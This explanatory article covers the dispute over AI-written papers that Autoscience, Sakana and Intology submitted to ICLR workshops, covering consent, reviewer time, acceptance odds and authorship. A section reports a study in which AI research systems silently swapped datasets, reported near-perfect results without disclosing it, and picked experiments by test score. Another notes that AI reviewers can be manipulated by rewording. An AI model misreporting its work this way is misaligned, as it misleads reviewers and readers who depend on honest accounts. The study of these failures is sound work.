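# The debate over disclosure, consent and peer review after Autoscience's AI-written papers

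## What did Autoscience submit, and why did it cause a dispute?

Autoscience Institute is a startup that builds software to automate machine-learning research. In March 2025 it announced that its AI system, Carl, had written papers that passed peer review, in which experts read a manuscript and advise whether to accept it for publication. The papers had gone to workshops of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading conferences in the field. The reviewers did not know that an AI system had written the papers. Researchers objected that the company had used unpaid reviewers, without their consent, to test and advertise a product. Autoscience argued that a sound result belongs in the scientific record regardless of who or what produced it.

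Two other companies, Sakana AI and Intology, announced similar results the same month, so the dispute widened to AI-written papers in general. Much of it concerns how workshops choose papers, a process unfamiliar to most people outside the field.

### How an ICLR workshop reviews a paper

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at large conferences, whereas most other sciences rely on journals. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) calls these conferences the primary and most prestigious venues for archival publication, meaning publication in a permanent, citable record. A workshop is a smaller, one-day meeting attached to a conference and devoted to a single topic. Researchers propose it, run it and choose its papers themselves. ICLR accepted 40 workshops for 2025, twice as many as the year before, and the organizers expected about 3,685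 submissions across all of them.

Rules vary somewhat between workshops. Two from 2025 are fair examples, though Carl's papers may have gone elsewhere. For the Building Trust in LLMs Workshop, authors removed their names, affiliations and acknowledgements from the manuscript and uploaded it to OpenReview, the website where reviewing takes place. Every author also needed an up-to-date OpenReview profile so that the organizers could avoid assigning the paper to reviewers with a conflict of interest. Papers over the page limit got a desk rejection, which meant the organizers turned them away before any reviewer saw them.

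Unpaid researchers review the remaining papers. Review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. This is meant to stop a famous name or laboratory from swaying the verdict, but it also keeps reviewers from noticing an unusual author. In early 2025, a reviewer would normally have assumed that people had written an anonymous manuscript.

Each reviewer writes comments and gives a score. At the workshop where Sakana AI tested its own system, a 6 meant "weak accept" and a 7 "accept". The process is quick. Re-Align's *ICLR 2025 Workshop on Representational Alignment* closed for submissions on 5 February, with reviews due by 21 February and decisions due on 3 March. At Building Trust, reviewers only had to read a paper's main text.

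In the final step, the meta-review, the organizers consider a paper's reviews together and decide whether to accept it, and they can go against the average score. Yamada and colleagues, who built a competing system, note that the organizers accepted Carl's papers even though each had received a rejection recommendation on average.

The main conference works on the same principle but requires more of authors, who respond to reviewers' criticisms and improve their papers. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) explains that workshops leave out this exchange, and that leading conferences typically accept 20 to 30 percent of submissions, while workshops like the one Sakana chose accept 60 to 70 percent. Workshop papers tend to report preliminary findings, and many later grow into conference papers. To leave that route open, both Re-Align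 and Building Trust were non-archival, meaning they put accepted papers online without publishing formal proceedings.

### Tiny papers

Carl's first accepted papers were tiny papers, a format that ICLR introduced in 2023. ICLR's *Tiny Papers in 2025* describes the format as a way to bring in beginners, people from under-represented groups and those with few resources, for whom a full conference paper may still be out of reach. A student with one experiment and almost no computing budget could write it up in a couple of pages and have their first experience of peer review.

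ICLR had a separate track for tiny papers for two years, then closed it in 2025 and required every workshop to take short papers instead. Building Trust set the length at two to four pages, and Re-Align at up to five. Re-Align also told authors of short papers that ICLR had earmarked them for possible help with the cost of attending. Press reports of Carl's success in "the Tiny Papers track" are therefore slightly inaccurate, since there was no single track or committee that year and each workshop's organizers made the decisions. A company with an unusual submission could have approached those organizers or ICLR's leadership.

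Some of the irritation that followed arose because ICLR had used the format to make room for newcomers, and a company submitted its product's output there. It is doubtful that Carl's papers kept any particular newcomer out, since Re-Align, for one, planned to show accepted papers online if they did not fit in the hall. Reviewers' time was more limited than presentation space.

### What Carl submitted

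Buntz (2025), in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically…*, reports that Carl began as a shortcut for coursework. Eliot Cowan, Autoscience's founder and chief executive, had several final projects to finish for machine-learning seminars. He found the process repetitive and wrote software to see how much of it a language model could do. Buntz reports that this grew into an ambition to fit ten years of AI research into one, eventually with hundreds of thousands of automated researchers building on each other's results.

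The system reads existing papers and proposes a hypothesis, then writes code to test it and plots the results, and finally drafts a paper. Autoscience's staff were still involved, from giving stop-or-continue signals to formatting citations.

Autoscience made four submissions to ICLR 2025 workshops, which accepted three. AI News (2025) carried the announcement on 3 March, the day the Re-Align workshop was due to notify authors. It reported that before submitting, staff went through every line of code written by Carl, the company's AI system, reran the experiments, and checked the ideas for novelty and the text for plagiarism. Researchers from institutions including MIT, Stanford and Berkeley also verified the work at a hackathon. Those researchers reviewed Carl's output by arrangement, but Autoscience had no such arrangement with ICLR's reviewers. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists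 May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that the reviewers did not know Carl was an AI system.

The acceptances became public at the same time as Autoscience's withdrawal of the papers. According to AI News, the company withdrew them to prevent "unnecessary controversy" while conferences worked out guidelines for research by autonomous systems. The withdrawal kept the papers out of the workshops, which met in Singapore at the end of April, but reviewers had already read and scored them.

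Within weeks, two other companies announced similar results. Sakana AI said that a paper by its system, The AI Scientist, had scored above the acceptance threshold at another ICLR workshop, and Intology reported workshop acceptances for its system, Zochi. On 19 March TechCrunch reported that ICLR had confirmed that Sakana gave notice before it submitted, while Intology and Autoscience did not. Both ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organizers had agreed to Sakana's request, which weakened any defence that notice was impractical.

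Cowan told Buntz that he wanted formal review because "putting outputs through peer review builds credibility" for the company's systems, just as it does for human scientists, and because it contributes to the scientific community. The first reason is close to the critics' own account, in which volunteers supplied a startup with a credential. Autoscience was still using that credential a year later, when it closed a $14 million seed round. Buntz (2026), in *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*, noted that the company calls Carl the first AI system to produce peer-reviewed research. How much the acceptances mattered to investors is unknown.

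### The planned NeurIPS workshop

Along with the withdrawal, Autoscience said it would propose a workshop for NeurIPS 2025, the next big conference to which it could still apply, where autonomous research systems could submit papers openly. That would have answered much of the criticism, since everyone who agreed to review there would have known that AI systems could have written the papers.

The workshop Autoscience planned seems never to have taken place, though there is no direct evidence either way, or of whether Autoscience submitted a proposal. The organizers of a NeurIPS 2026 workshop on AI and robot scientists advertise their track for AI-authored research as the first at any NeurIPS workshop. They could hardly say this if Autoscience had held its workshop the year before, since such a track was central to its plan. In their announcement, they list Sakana's ICLR paper among the developments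 that made the new workshop urgent.

### The April paper

On 26 April 2025, just before the ICLR workshops met, Buntz reported that one of them had accepted another paper by Carl, *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations*. An improved version of Carl had developed the full-length paper from an idea in the earlier submissions. Autoscience said that people had made only minor edits to citations and formatting.

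The paper is about refusals, in which a chatbot declines a request, for instance because it is dangerous. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The study used logistic regression, a simple statistical method for sorting cases into two groups, to predict from the hidden state at the answer's first token whether the model would refuse. The prediction was right for 93.1 percent of the examples kept aside for testing. The study then flipped the model's decision by altering these hidden states directly. This second result matters more because it is evidence that the early state helps cause the refusal rather than merely accompanying it.

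ICLR's website lists the paper. The abstract uses the customary "we" and does not mention an AI author. The facts that matter most to the dispute remain unclear: which workshop accepted the paper, whether Autoscience told the organizers about Carl, and whether it withdrew this paper as it had the others. The listing alone does not prove that the paper stayed in the programme.

Autoscience may have submitted the full-length paper before the March argument began, although the date of the announcement suggests that it did so after withdrawing three papers that month to avoid controversy. Building Trust and Re-Align both closed submissions in the first half of February and gave their decisions by 5 March, and the workshop that accepted the full-length paper may have kept a similar calendar. Autoscience certainly publicized this acceptance after the argument, when the guidelines it had called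 for did not yet exist.

### Autoscience's position

Autoscience set out two principles in its March announcement, which AI News quotes. The first is that "legitimate results should be added to the public knowledge base", and that research meeting the academic community's standards should not be automatically disqualified because of its origin. The second is that transparent science needs proper attribution, and that work generated purely by AI "should be discernable from that produced by humans".

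The first principle is much like the idea behind double-blind review, that an author's identity should not determine how a result is judged. Taken alone, it is even a reason not to disclose that a machine wrote a paper, since reviewers who know may mark it down. Sakana AI, which did give notice, says it is a difficult question whether reviewers should first judge such work on its merits, to avoid bias against it.

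The second principle is harder to square with what Autoscience did, because nobody at the workshops could discern during review that the work was Carl's. The company could reply that the principle applies only to the published record, not to review. If so, Autoscience kept its word with the tiny papers, because it named Carl as their source when it announced them and withdrew them before the workshops met. It could also point to the word "purely" in the principle and argue that the papers may never have been purely AI work, since staff had helped with them. But that argument is hard to reconcile with the company's presentation of Carl as an automated research scientist, and with Cowan's description of the research as "end-to-end AI-generated".

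The reply about timing is the better one, but it is incomplete. Blind review only requires that reviewers not know who the authors are, so Autoscience could have told the organizers privately what Carl was and let them decide whether to take the papers and what to tell their reviewers. The company did say that organizers might need time to write guidelines for systems like Carl, but it said this after the organizers had already made their decisions on Carl's papers.

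## Should reviewers have been told, and could they refuse?

Critics in March 2025 wanted companies to tell a workshop's organizers that an AI system had written a paper, wanted the reviewers to know as well, and wanted somebody to have the right to refuse. They treated these three demands as one, although organizers can know without reviewers knowing, and reviewers can know without being able to refuse. Autoscience and Intology had met none of the demands, so few people had reason to separate them.

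### What the critics wanted

Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, an assistant professor of computer science at UC San Diego, was mainly concerned with reviewers. In a post quoted in TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025), he complained that companies were using peer review as their "human evals" (tests in which people judge a system's output), although "no one consented to providing this free labor". He ended by asking companies to disclose such papers to the editors. Disclosure would not fully address his complaint unless editors can consent on reviewers' behalf.

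Workshop organizers could perhaps consent to AI-written submissions on their reviewers' behalf. People who volunteer to review for a workshop agree to read papers they haven't seen, and they let the organizers decide which submissions go out for review. On that view, the organizers' permission is enough. But the volunteers had agreed to help other researchers, not a company testing its product.

Sakana asked to run its experiment at an ICLR workshop that Ashwinee Panda, a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Maryland, was helping to organize, and the organizers said no. Panda objected in a post that other companies had never given organizers that choice. TechCrunch quoted the post as calling it bad to submit AI papers "without contacting the [reviewers]", but the bracketed word replaced "PCs", short for program chairs, the people who run a workshop. The change turned a complaint about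 bypassing organizers into one about bypassing reviewers, although Panda also accused the companies of disrespecting reviewers' time.

Alexander Doria, co-founder of the AI startup Pleias, argued that researchers who evaluate AI systems should be "fully compensated for their time", which notice alone would not provide. He proposed that a regulated company or public agency do the work for a fee. Sakana had asked first, but its openness did not satisfy everyone. Another researcher, Tuhin Chakrabarty, appears to have been replying to Sakana in a critical post, and Ammanabrolu complained about "all these AI scientist papers" without exempting Sakana's.

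### How Sakana went about it

Sakana's team first sought ethics approval for its study. Yamada and colleagues report that the University of British Columbia's Behavioral Research Ethics Board approved it, with the peer reviewers as human participants. A company that submits a paper to a workshop is ordinarily just an author, but if it does so to find out how reviewers will respond, it is also running an experiment on them. Sakana's team accepted the obligations that come with running such an experiment.

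The team then got permission from ICLR's leadership and from the organizers of I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB), a workshop that collects cases where deep learning fails in practice. Sakana AI says it settled on three papers after talking to the organizers, to avoid overburdening reviewers. The AI Scientist wrote 37 complete manuscripts on the three chosen ideas, according to Yamada and colleagues' supplement, and the team's researchers picked one for each idea to submit.

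Everyone involved also agreed in advance that Sakana would withdraw the papers after review, whatever the scores. The organizers would then desk-reject them and keep them off OpenReview's public pages. Yamada and colleagues say they did not want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before the field had standards for disclosing and evaluating it. Autoscience withdrew its first papers too, but only after the workshops had accepted them.

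Sakana's team asked the three reviewers of its successful paper for permission to publish their reviews. Two agreed and the third did not reply, so Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) included only two reviews in their technical report. Intology quoted reviewers' praise of Zochi's work in a post on X, and Autoscience published reviews of Carl's papers. It is unclear whether either company asked the reviewers first.

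### When did Sakana's reviewers find out?

Sakana's team has given conflicting answers. In the 2025 technical report, Yamada and colleagues write twice that reviewers knew in advance that some submissions might be AI-generated and could opt out. But where the report discusses withdrawing the papers, they write that reviewers "were informed of the experiment only after peer review". In their 2026 paper, they repeat only the first account, that reviewers knew beforehand that a small number of papers were AI-written, did not know which ones, and could decline to review them.

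In ICBINB's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2025), the organizers told reviewers that 3 of the 43 submissions were AI-generated and that ICLR's workshop chairs had approved this "small experiment". They did not name Sakana or The AI Scientist. Anyone who preferred not to review such papers could email the organizers by 11 February and, if necessary, get a different assignment. Reviews were due on 28 February. The contradictory sentence in the technical report is therefore probably a drafting error, or a clumsy way of saying that reviewers learned only afterwards which papers were AI-generated.

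Reviewers could refuse, but TechCrunch goes too far in writing that Sakana "obtained the peer reviewers' consent". The organizers treated silence as agreement. The notice comes below the reviewing instructions, so a reviewer who skimmed the page could have missed it and reviewed an AI-written paper without deciding to. The ICBINB organizers called being assigned such a paper "possible, though unlikely". A reviewer with three randomly assigned papers had about a one in five chance of getting at least one AI-written paper.

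Asking reviewers to opt in would have been stronger, and it looks feasible at this scale. Three papers with three reviewers each would have needed at most nine volunteers. But people who volunteer to review AI-written papers may be unusually favourable towards them.

### Would reviewers mark down a labelled paper?

The best argument for telling reviewers nothing is Sakana's worry that they would be biased against AI-written work. The worry is plausible, but Sakana's team offers no measurement of the bias, so it is hard to say how much secrecy the bias could justify.

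Some lower scores would be fair. Language models are known for inventing references and misattributing ideas, so a reviewer who knows that one wrote a paper has good reason to check the citations more carefully, and may find errors they would otherwise miss. Sakana AI admits that The AI Scientist credited a well-known type of neural network to a 2016 textbook instead of the researchers who introduced it in 1997. Neither of the two published reviews mentions the mistake.

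ICBINB's notice was a compromise between telling reviewers nothing and labeling each AI-written paper. Reviewers knew that about 7 percent of the submissions were AI-written, but not which ones. Even with the notice, one of Sakana's three submissions scored above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance.

The compromise makes reviewers a little suspicious of every paper, including the 40 that Sakana had not submitted, and a student with a stiff prose style might be judged more harshly as a result. The opt-out has the opposite effect if the reviewers most hostile to AI-written papers use it, because those papers then get more favorable reviews than they would elsewhere. Three papers at one workshop cannot show which effect is larger. To find out, someone would have to give the same papers to two groups of reviewers and warn only one of them.

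None of this is a good reason to hide the experiment from organizers. They make the final decision, so their prejudice could matter too, but Sakana AI had agreed to withdraw its papers, which left the organizers with nothing to decide. Sakana AI notes that the organizers did not carry out a meta-review for this reason. A company that only wants to know how reviewers score its papers loses very little by telling the organizers, but one that wants to announce an acceptance has more to lose because the organizers might refuse, as Panda's workshop did.

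### The cost in reviewers' time

Autoscience submitted four papers. If each had three reviewers, as Sakana's successful paper did, and each review took two to four hours, the reviewers did 24 to 48 hours of unpaid work in total, roughly one person's working week. The time per review comes from a *Nature* survey, cited by TechCrunch, in which 40 percent of academics reported spending that long. The real total was probably lower, because workshop papers are short and tiny papers are shorter still.

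That is very little compared with the thousands of submissions ICLR's workshops expected that year. Ammanabrolu's complaint doesn't depend on the total, since taking even two hours of someone's time for a product test without asking is objectionable. The workload argument against Autoscience, though, depends on what would happen if many others did the same.

They could afford to. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* reports that The AI Scientist could produce a passable paper within 15 hours, for around $140 according to Jeff Clune, one of the project's leaders. On the assumptions above, reviewing one paper takes 6 to 12 hours of expert time. Even at 6 hours, the review costs more than the paper if the reviewer's time is worth more than about $23 an hour. The comparison is rough because the $140 may not cover discarded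 drafts or the time of the researchers who chose among them.

Yamada and colleagues selected which papers to submit, work that a less careful company could have left to volunteer reviewers. They note that they could have sent everything to peer review instead, "which we did not want to do". Reviewing all 37 manuscripts would have taken 222 to 444 hours, at 6 to 12 hours per manuscript. Yanan Sui of Tsinghua University, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that AI-written papers would probably make things "much worse".

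Reviewers had little time to spare. According to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025), reviewers for ICLR's 2026 main conference had to review an average of five papers each in two weeks, which a senior programme chair called much more than in the past. At two to four hours per paper, that is 10 to 20 hours of unpaid work.

### A workshop that measured the problem

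The best evidence of what this looks like at a workshop comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, with only seven months between the last two editions. Its program chairs, who are specialists in the subject, read hundreds of the 2026 abstracts and often read one three times without understanding what it claimed.

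The chairs then ran every submission and review from all three editions through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and recorded what share of each paper's chunks it flagged as AI-generated. Heavily flagged writing became more common with each edition. It was also more common in single-author papers, whose share of submissions rose from about 9 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in 2026. The chairs did not try to estimate how much of the growth was due to AI, and some of it surely reflects a young field attracting more people.

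Before reviewing began in 2026, the chairs used software to pick out abstracts that looked heavily AI-generated and bibliographies that seemed to contain invented references. One chair checked each flagged paper by hand, and they desk-rejected 59 of the 801 submissions for incomprehensible abstracts or flagrant fabrication. Many low-effort AI-generated papers still got through, and reviewers frequently complained about having to spend time on them.

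Reviewers seem to have caught many of the weak papers. Papers heavily flagged as AI-written had a much lower acceptance rate than those that read as human-written, and more than 90 percent of the spotlight papers, the workshop's top tier, had under a quarter of their text flagged. That is reassuring about quality, but screening out the weak papers took reviewers' time.

However, a detector measures style and cannot show who did the research. Someone who ran every experiment and then had a chatbot tidy up the English could get a high score, while a paper by a system like Carl could get a low one if a person rewrote the text. The workshop's figures therefore show how much of the writing looks like a language model's, not how many papers had ideas and experiments that came from one.

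In 2026, Pangram also marked 17 percent of the reviews as fully AI-generated. Among papers that it confidently classed as AI-generated, these reviews gave an average recommendation of 3.82, compared with 3.08 from human-written reviews. When the chairs looked at 24 such papers that had received at least one review of each kind, the gap was 1.38 points. Because this comparison uses reviews of the same papers, the gap cannot be explained by AI-generated reviews going to better papers. It does not show that AI-generated reviews favor AI-written text in particular, because reviewers who let a chatbot write their reviews may be lenient with every paper.

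### Could AI do the reviewing?

If AI systems can write papers, perhaps they can also review them, which would spare the volunteers. Sakana's team had already built an automated reviewer. Yamada and colleagues report that it rated all three of their submissions below the bar for a major conference. After they adjusted its instructions to suit a workshop, it put one paper above the bar, the same one the human reviewers favoured. A match on three papers, after an adjustment, is weak evidence, but a company can still get a rough idea of its papers' quality without using reviewers' time.

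Much stronger evidence arrived in October 2026. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared 134 expert reviews of 124 papers with Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of the same papers. The expert reviews came from a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. The main judge was GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, and former journal editors judged a sample without knowing which reviews were the AI's. The AI reviews won on every criterion by wide margins. They contained no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the experts'.

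Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked expert scientists to judge AI reviews point by point, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6 percent of papers. Both tests used different models from King and Worthington's, which may explain part of the difference in results.

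Even the October result covers only part of a workshop reviewer's job. The Harvard service asks for constructive advice and tells reviewers not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular journal's standard, whereas a workshop has to accept or reject papers. Authors who want an acceptance also have a reason to trick the reviewer, unlike those who want private advice on a draft. Baumann and colleagues found in 2026 that rewording a paper can manipulate AI reviewers. A company that generates papers for about $140 each could try many wordings and submit the one an AI reviewer rates highest. King and Worthington did not measure the collective consequences of switching to AI reviews.

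The service itself is closer to what Doria asked for. Its reviewers know what they have signed up for, and they get paid.

Disclosure is also an issue when AI writes the reviews. Slashdot reports that Pangram flagged 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. If the detector is roughly right, thousands of authors who expected a human expert's opinion got a language model's. By contrast, King and Worthington report that AAAI-26, another large AI conference, added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

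## What does a workshop acceptance show, and who deserves the credit?

Cowan told Buntz that Carl's three acceptances were "a demonstration that this kind of automated research is possible". Getting a paper into an ICLR workshop is not very hard, though, which somewhat limits what the acceptances demonstrate.

### Acceptance rates

Yamada and colleagues report that ICBINB, the workshop where they tested The AI Scientist, accepted 70 percent of its submissions, against 32 percent at ICLR's 2025 main conference. Reviewers gave one of their three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which placed it in the top 45 percent of submissions. The organizers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it if Sakana had not withdrawn it.

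Sakana's researchers also reviewed the three papers and judged none good enough for the main conference. They have been less consistent about whether the papers met the workshop standard. In its 2025 announcement, Sakana AI suggested that all three might, but a year later Yamada and colleagues wrote that only one did.

Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was unimpressed. In Scientific American, she asked whether a mediocre graduate student would "get one paper in three accepted" by a workshop that takes 70 percent of submissions, and answered "Sure!" Three average submissions to such a workshop would usually produce two or three acceptances, and one or none only about 22 percent of the time. With one acceptance, The AI Scientist therefore did a little worse than an average submitter, although three papers are too few to be sure. Its speed was more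 remarkable. Schneider said that a graduate student might take a full semester to write a first accepted workshop paper, and The AI Scientist could do it in 15 hours.

Carl's three acceptances out of four look better, but the acceptance rates at its workshops are not known. Suppose that those workshops were like ICBINB and each paper had a 70 percent chance. The probability of at least three acceptances would then be:

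4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 + 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.41 + 0.24 = 0.65

The 0.41 is the chance that exactly three of the four papers get in, counting the four ways one could be rejected, and the 0.24 is the chance that all four do. If the workshops accepted 60 percent of papers, the chance of at least three acceptances would fall to 48 percent. At the main conference's rate of 32 percent, it would be 10 percent.

The 65 percent is how often four average submissions would do at least as well as Carl's did, not the probability that Carl got lucky. The result therefore gives little reason to think that Carl was better than the average submitter, and no reason to think it was worse. Most of the other submitters were presumably trained researchers, so keeping up with them was an achievement for software in early 2025.

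The calculation also treats the four decisions as independent, which they may not have been. If several of the papers went to the same lenient workshop, they would tend to be accepted together.

People also chose which papers to submit. Yamada and colleagues filtered The AI Scientist's output at every stage, and picked the final three papers because they fit the workshop's topic, had working code that matched the idea, and were formatted correctly. It is unclear how many drafts Autoscience had to choose from. By April, Cowan was telling Buntz that the company sometimes produced more papers than its staff could read. A system's best few papers can have a much higher acceptance rate than its output as a whole.

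### Autoscience's comparison with Sakana

On 17 March 2025, R&D World (2025) added an editor's note to its article on Sakana's result, reporting that Autoscience claimed to have reached a similar milestone earlier. Autoscience also argued that its result was stronger, for three reasons reported by Buntz: Carl had a higher success rate, its papers had gone through meta-review, and it had submitted to standard workshops instead of a niche one for negative results.

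The difference in success rates means very little, because the two systems had only seven papers and four acceptances between them. If the four acceptances had been distributed at random among the seven papers, Carl would have received at least three of them 37 percent of the time.

The point about negative results is fairer, because a workshop about failures suits an automated system whose experiments often go wrong. The AI Scientist's accepted paper reported one such failure, in which a new way of training neural networks to combine familiar elements in unfamiliar ways ran into obstacles. Sakana AI replies that science badly needs somewhere to publish negative results. That is a good defence of the workshop, but it does not show that the workshop was as hard to get into as others.

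Sakana AI similarly complains that Carl's papers went to a track with lower requirements than most. The complaint has some merit, because workshops did take short papers to encourage newcomers.

Autoscience's best argument is that Carl's papers passed meta-review, where the organizers decided to accept them, whereas nobody made a final decision on Sakana's. But the reviewers had on average recommended rejection, so the papers were accepted only because the organizers overruled them. Organizers who do that for a short paper may be weighing a newcomer's promise as much as the work, in which case Carl benefited from encouragement meant for students.

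### What reviewers cannot see in a paper

Acceptance at a more selective venue would not settle the matter, because reviewers mostly judge a finished manuscript and see little of the work behind it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) investigated what a manuscript can hide. They tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory, which the chip company AMD built with Johns Hopkins University, and the second version of The AI Scientist, which wrote Sakana's workshop papers. They did not test Carl, which is not open source.

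The researchers invented a problem so that it could not have been in either system's training data. Each example is a string of coloured shapes, and the task is to train a model to identify which strings obey a hidden rule. They then looked for four faults that would make a paper's results look better than they should.

One was picking easy tests. The researchers offered each system 20 datasets of graded difficulty, with meaningless names, and asked it to choose four. When The AI Scientist could see the best previous score on each dataset, a strong clue to its difficulty, the easiest group rose from 18 to 47 percent of its choices. Agent Laboratory showed no such preference and took the first four datasets on the list in 82 percent of the runs where it made a choice.

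Another was training on the test data, which is like seeing the exam answers in advance. To catch this, the researchers gave 20 or 30 percent of the test examples the wrong label. Even a model that had learned the true rule could then score only about 80 or 70 percent, so a score well above that would be suspicious. Neither system had trained on the test data. But in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist had replaced the dataset with a smaller sample or one it had made up, and in four of those five it reported accuracies between 97 and 100 percent. Its papers sometimes did not mention the swap. Agent Laboratory made a similar swap twice and did not disclose it either time.

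Luo and colleagues also checked whether the systems reported only the most flattering measure of success. They found no evidence of that, although the choice of measure was often arbitrary. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order in which the instructions listed the measures.

The most worrying results concerned which experiments the systems chose to report. A researcher with several versions of a method should choose between them without looking at the test scores, then run the test once at the end. Otherwise the researcher could try many versions and publish whichever scored highest by chance. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst, and then reversed the test scores so that the weakest candidate had the highest score. After the reversal, The AI Scientist picked the weakest candidate 49 percent of the time, up from zero, and Agent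 Laboratory picked it 10 percent of the time, up from 1 percent.

A paper based on such a choice can look sound because it leaves out the experiments that did worse. To measure how much this matters for review, Luo and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audit 200 projects for each fault. Half of the projects contained the fault, which the researchers sometimes planted themselves because the systems had not produced enough cases. The model saw either the paper alone or the paper with the code and the system's step-by-step logs.

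| Fault | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Picking easy or unsuitable datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing measures of success | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Choosing experiments by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Given only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Luo and colleagues did not test human experts, who might do better, but even an expert cannot find a discarded experiment in a paper that omits it.

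Luo and colleagues therefore want conferences and journals to require the complete logs and code for any research by such a system, and to audit them. There is a strong case for collecting this material but a weaker one for trusting an automated verdict on it, because even with the logs and code the auditor wrongly flagged 30 percent of the sound projects. If one paper in ten had a given fault, more than three-quarters of the papers flagged for that fault would not have it. Reviewers could use an audit like this to decide where to look, but it should not be enough on its own to reject a paper.

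Autoscience did some of this work in private when its staff read all of Carl's code and reran the experiments. Rerunning an experiment is a good way to catch invented numbers, but it does not catch selective reporting, because the luckiest of ten experiments may well give the same result when someone reruns the code. It is unknown whether Carl reports results selectively, and ICLR's reviewers had no way to find out.

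### From workshops to a main conference

Later in 2025, the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading venue for research on language technology, accepted a paper by Intology's Zochi. This answered an objection critics could have raised in March, that AI systems had only got papers into workshops.

Scientific American reports that human researchers were involved in verifying the results before submission and in communicating with the reviewers. It is not clear whether Intology's staff wrote the replies or only passed on Zochi's, which matters because workshops leave that exchange out. One acceptance shows only that such a paper can get in, and nobody can work out a success rate without knowing how many Intology submitted.

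These results are all from 2025, and AI has done much harder things since. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in November 2026. He had worked on it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so referees did not need to confirm that it was correct.

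Machine-learning experiments have no equivalent. A computer can rerun Carl's code, but it cannot confirm that the experiment was a fair test or that the finding was worthwhile.

### What people did for Carl

According to AI News, Autoscience's staff told Carl to "continue" or "stop" at certain stages of each project. They also put the citations and formatting in order by hand. Carl sometimes relied on new OpenAI models that software could not yet call directly, so staff copied and pasted the outputs. For the first paper, they also helped to write the related-work section, which places a study among earlier ones, and refined the language. Autoscience said that updates to Carl made this help unnecessary for later submissions.

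"AI-written" is a reasonable description if it means that the ideas, the experiments and most of the text came from Carl, as Autoscience maintains. Cowan's phrase "end-to-end AI-generated" is harder to defend, at least for the first paper. Sakana AI called Carl's papers "partially AI-generated" and contrasted them with its own papers, in which nobody had changed a word.

The stop-or-continue signals are the difficult case. Autoscience says they save computing resources without influencing the specifics of the research. Yamada and colleagues defend their own filtering similarly, arguing that without it The AI Scientist would have produced the same papers, but among many others and at greater cost. That is true of the papers, but the filtering still affected how many of the submissions succeeded. Deciding which projects deserve to continue is also part of a research supervisor's job.

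Luo and colleagues class Carl and Zochi as systems that assist human scientists. They describe how human experts had to approve the work before the experiments, before the writing, and once the paper was finished. By that account, Autoscience's title for Carl, "automated research scientist", is too generous. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, goes further and rejects the word "scientist" for any such tool.

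### Can an AI system be an author?

Autoscience asked for a label that would let readers tell AI work from human work, but such a label doesn't determine who should be listed as the author. Intology listed human authors on Zochi's ACL paper. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another leading conference, barred AI authors in 2026.

ICML's position is the usual one. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, notes that most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. Pennock reaches the same conclusion and argues that scientists who use these tools must oversee them carefully, disclose the tools' contributions, and answer any questions about the research.

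Mathematicians have argued the most about who deserves credit, because AI systems have been solving problems whose solutions would make a human author famous. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed and more than 4,400 people have signed, reserves credit and responsibility for humans. It argues that AI can obscure the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace it. The models learned from published mathematics and often fail to cite the work they draw on.

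Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really* reports that Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers has not endorsed the Declaration, partly because he thinks AI should be eligible for authorship too. He asks readers to imagine a future system that reads the literature by itself and solves many of the problems it finds. Carl was supposed to be an early version of this for machine learning, although its staff still decided which projects went ahead.

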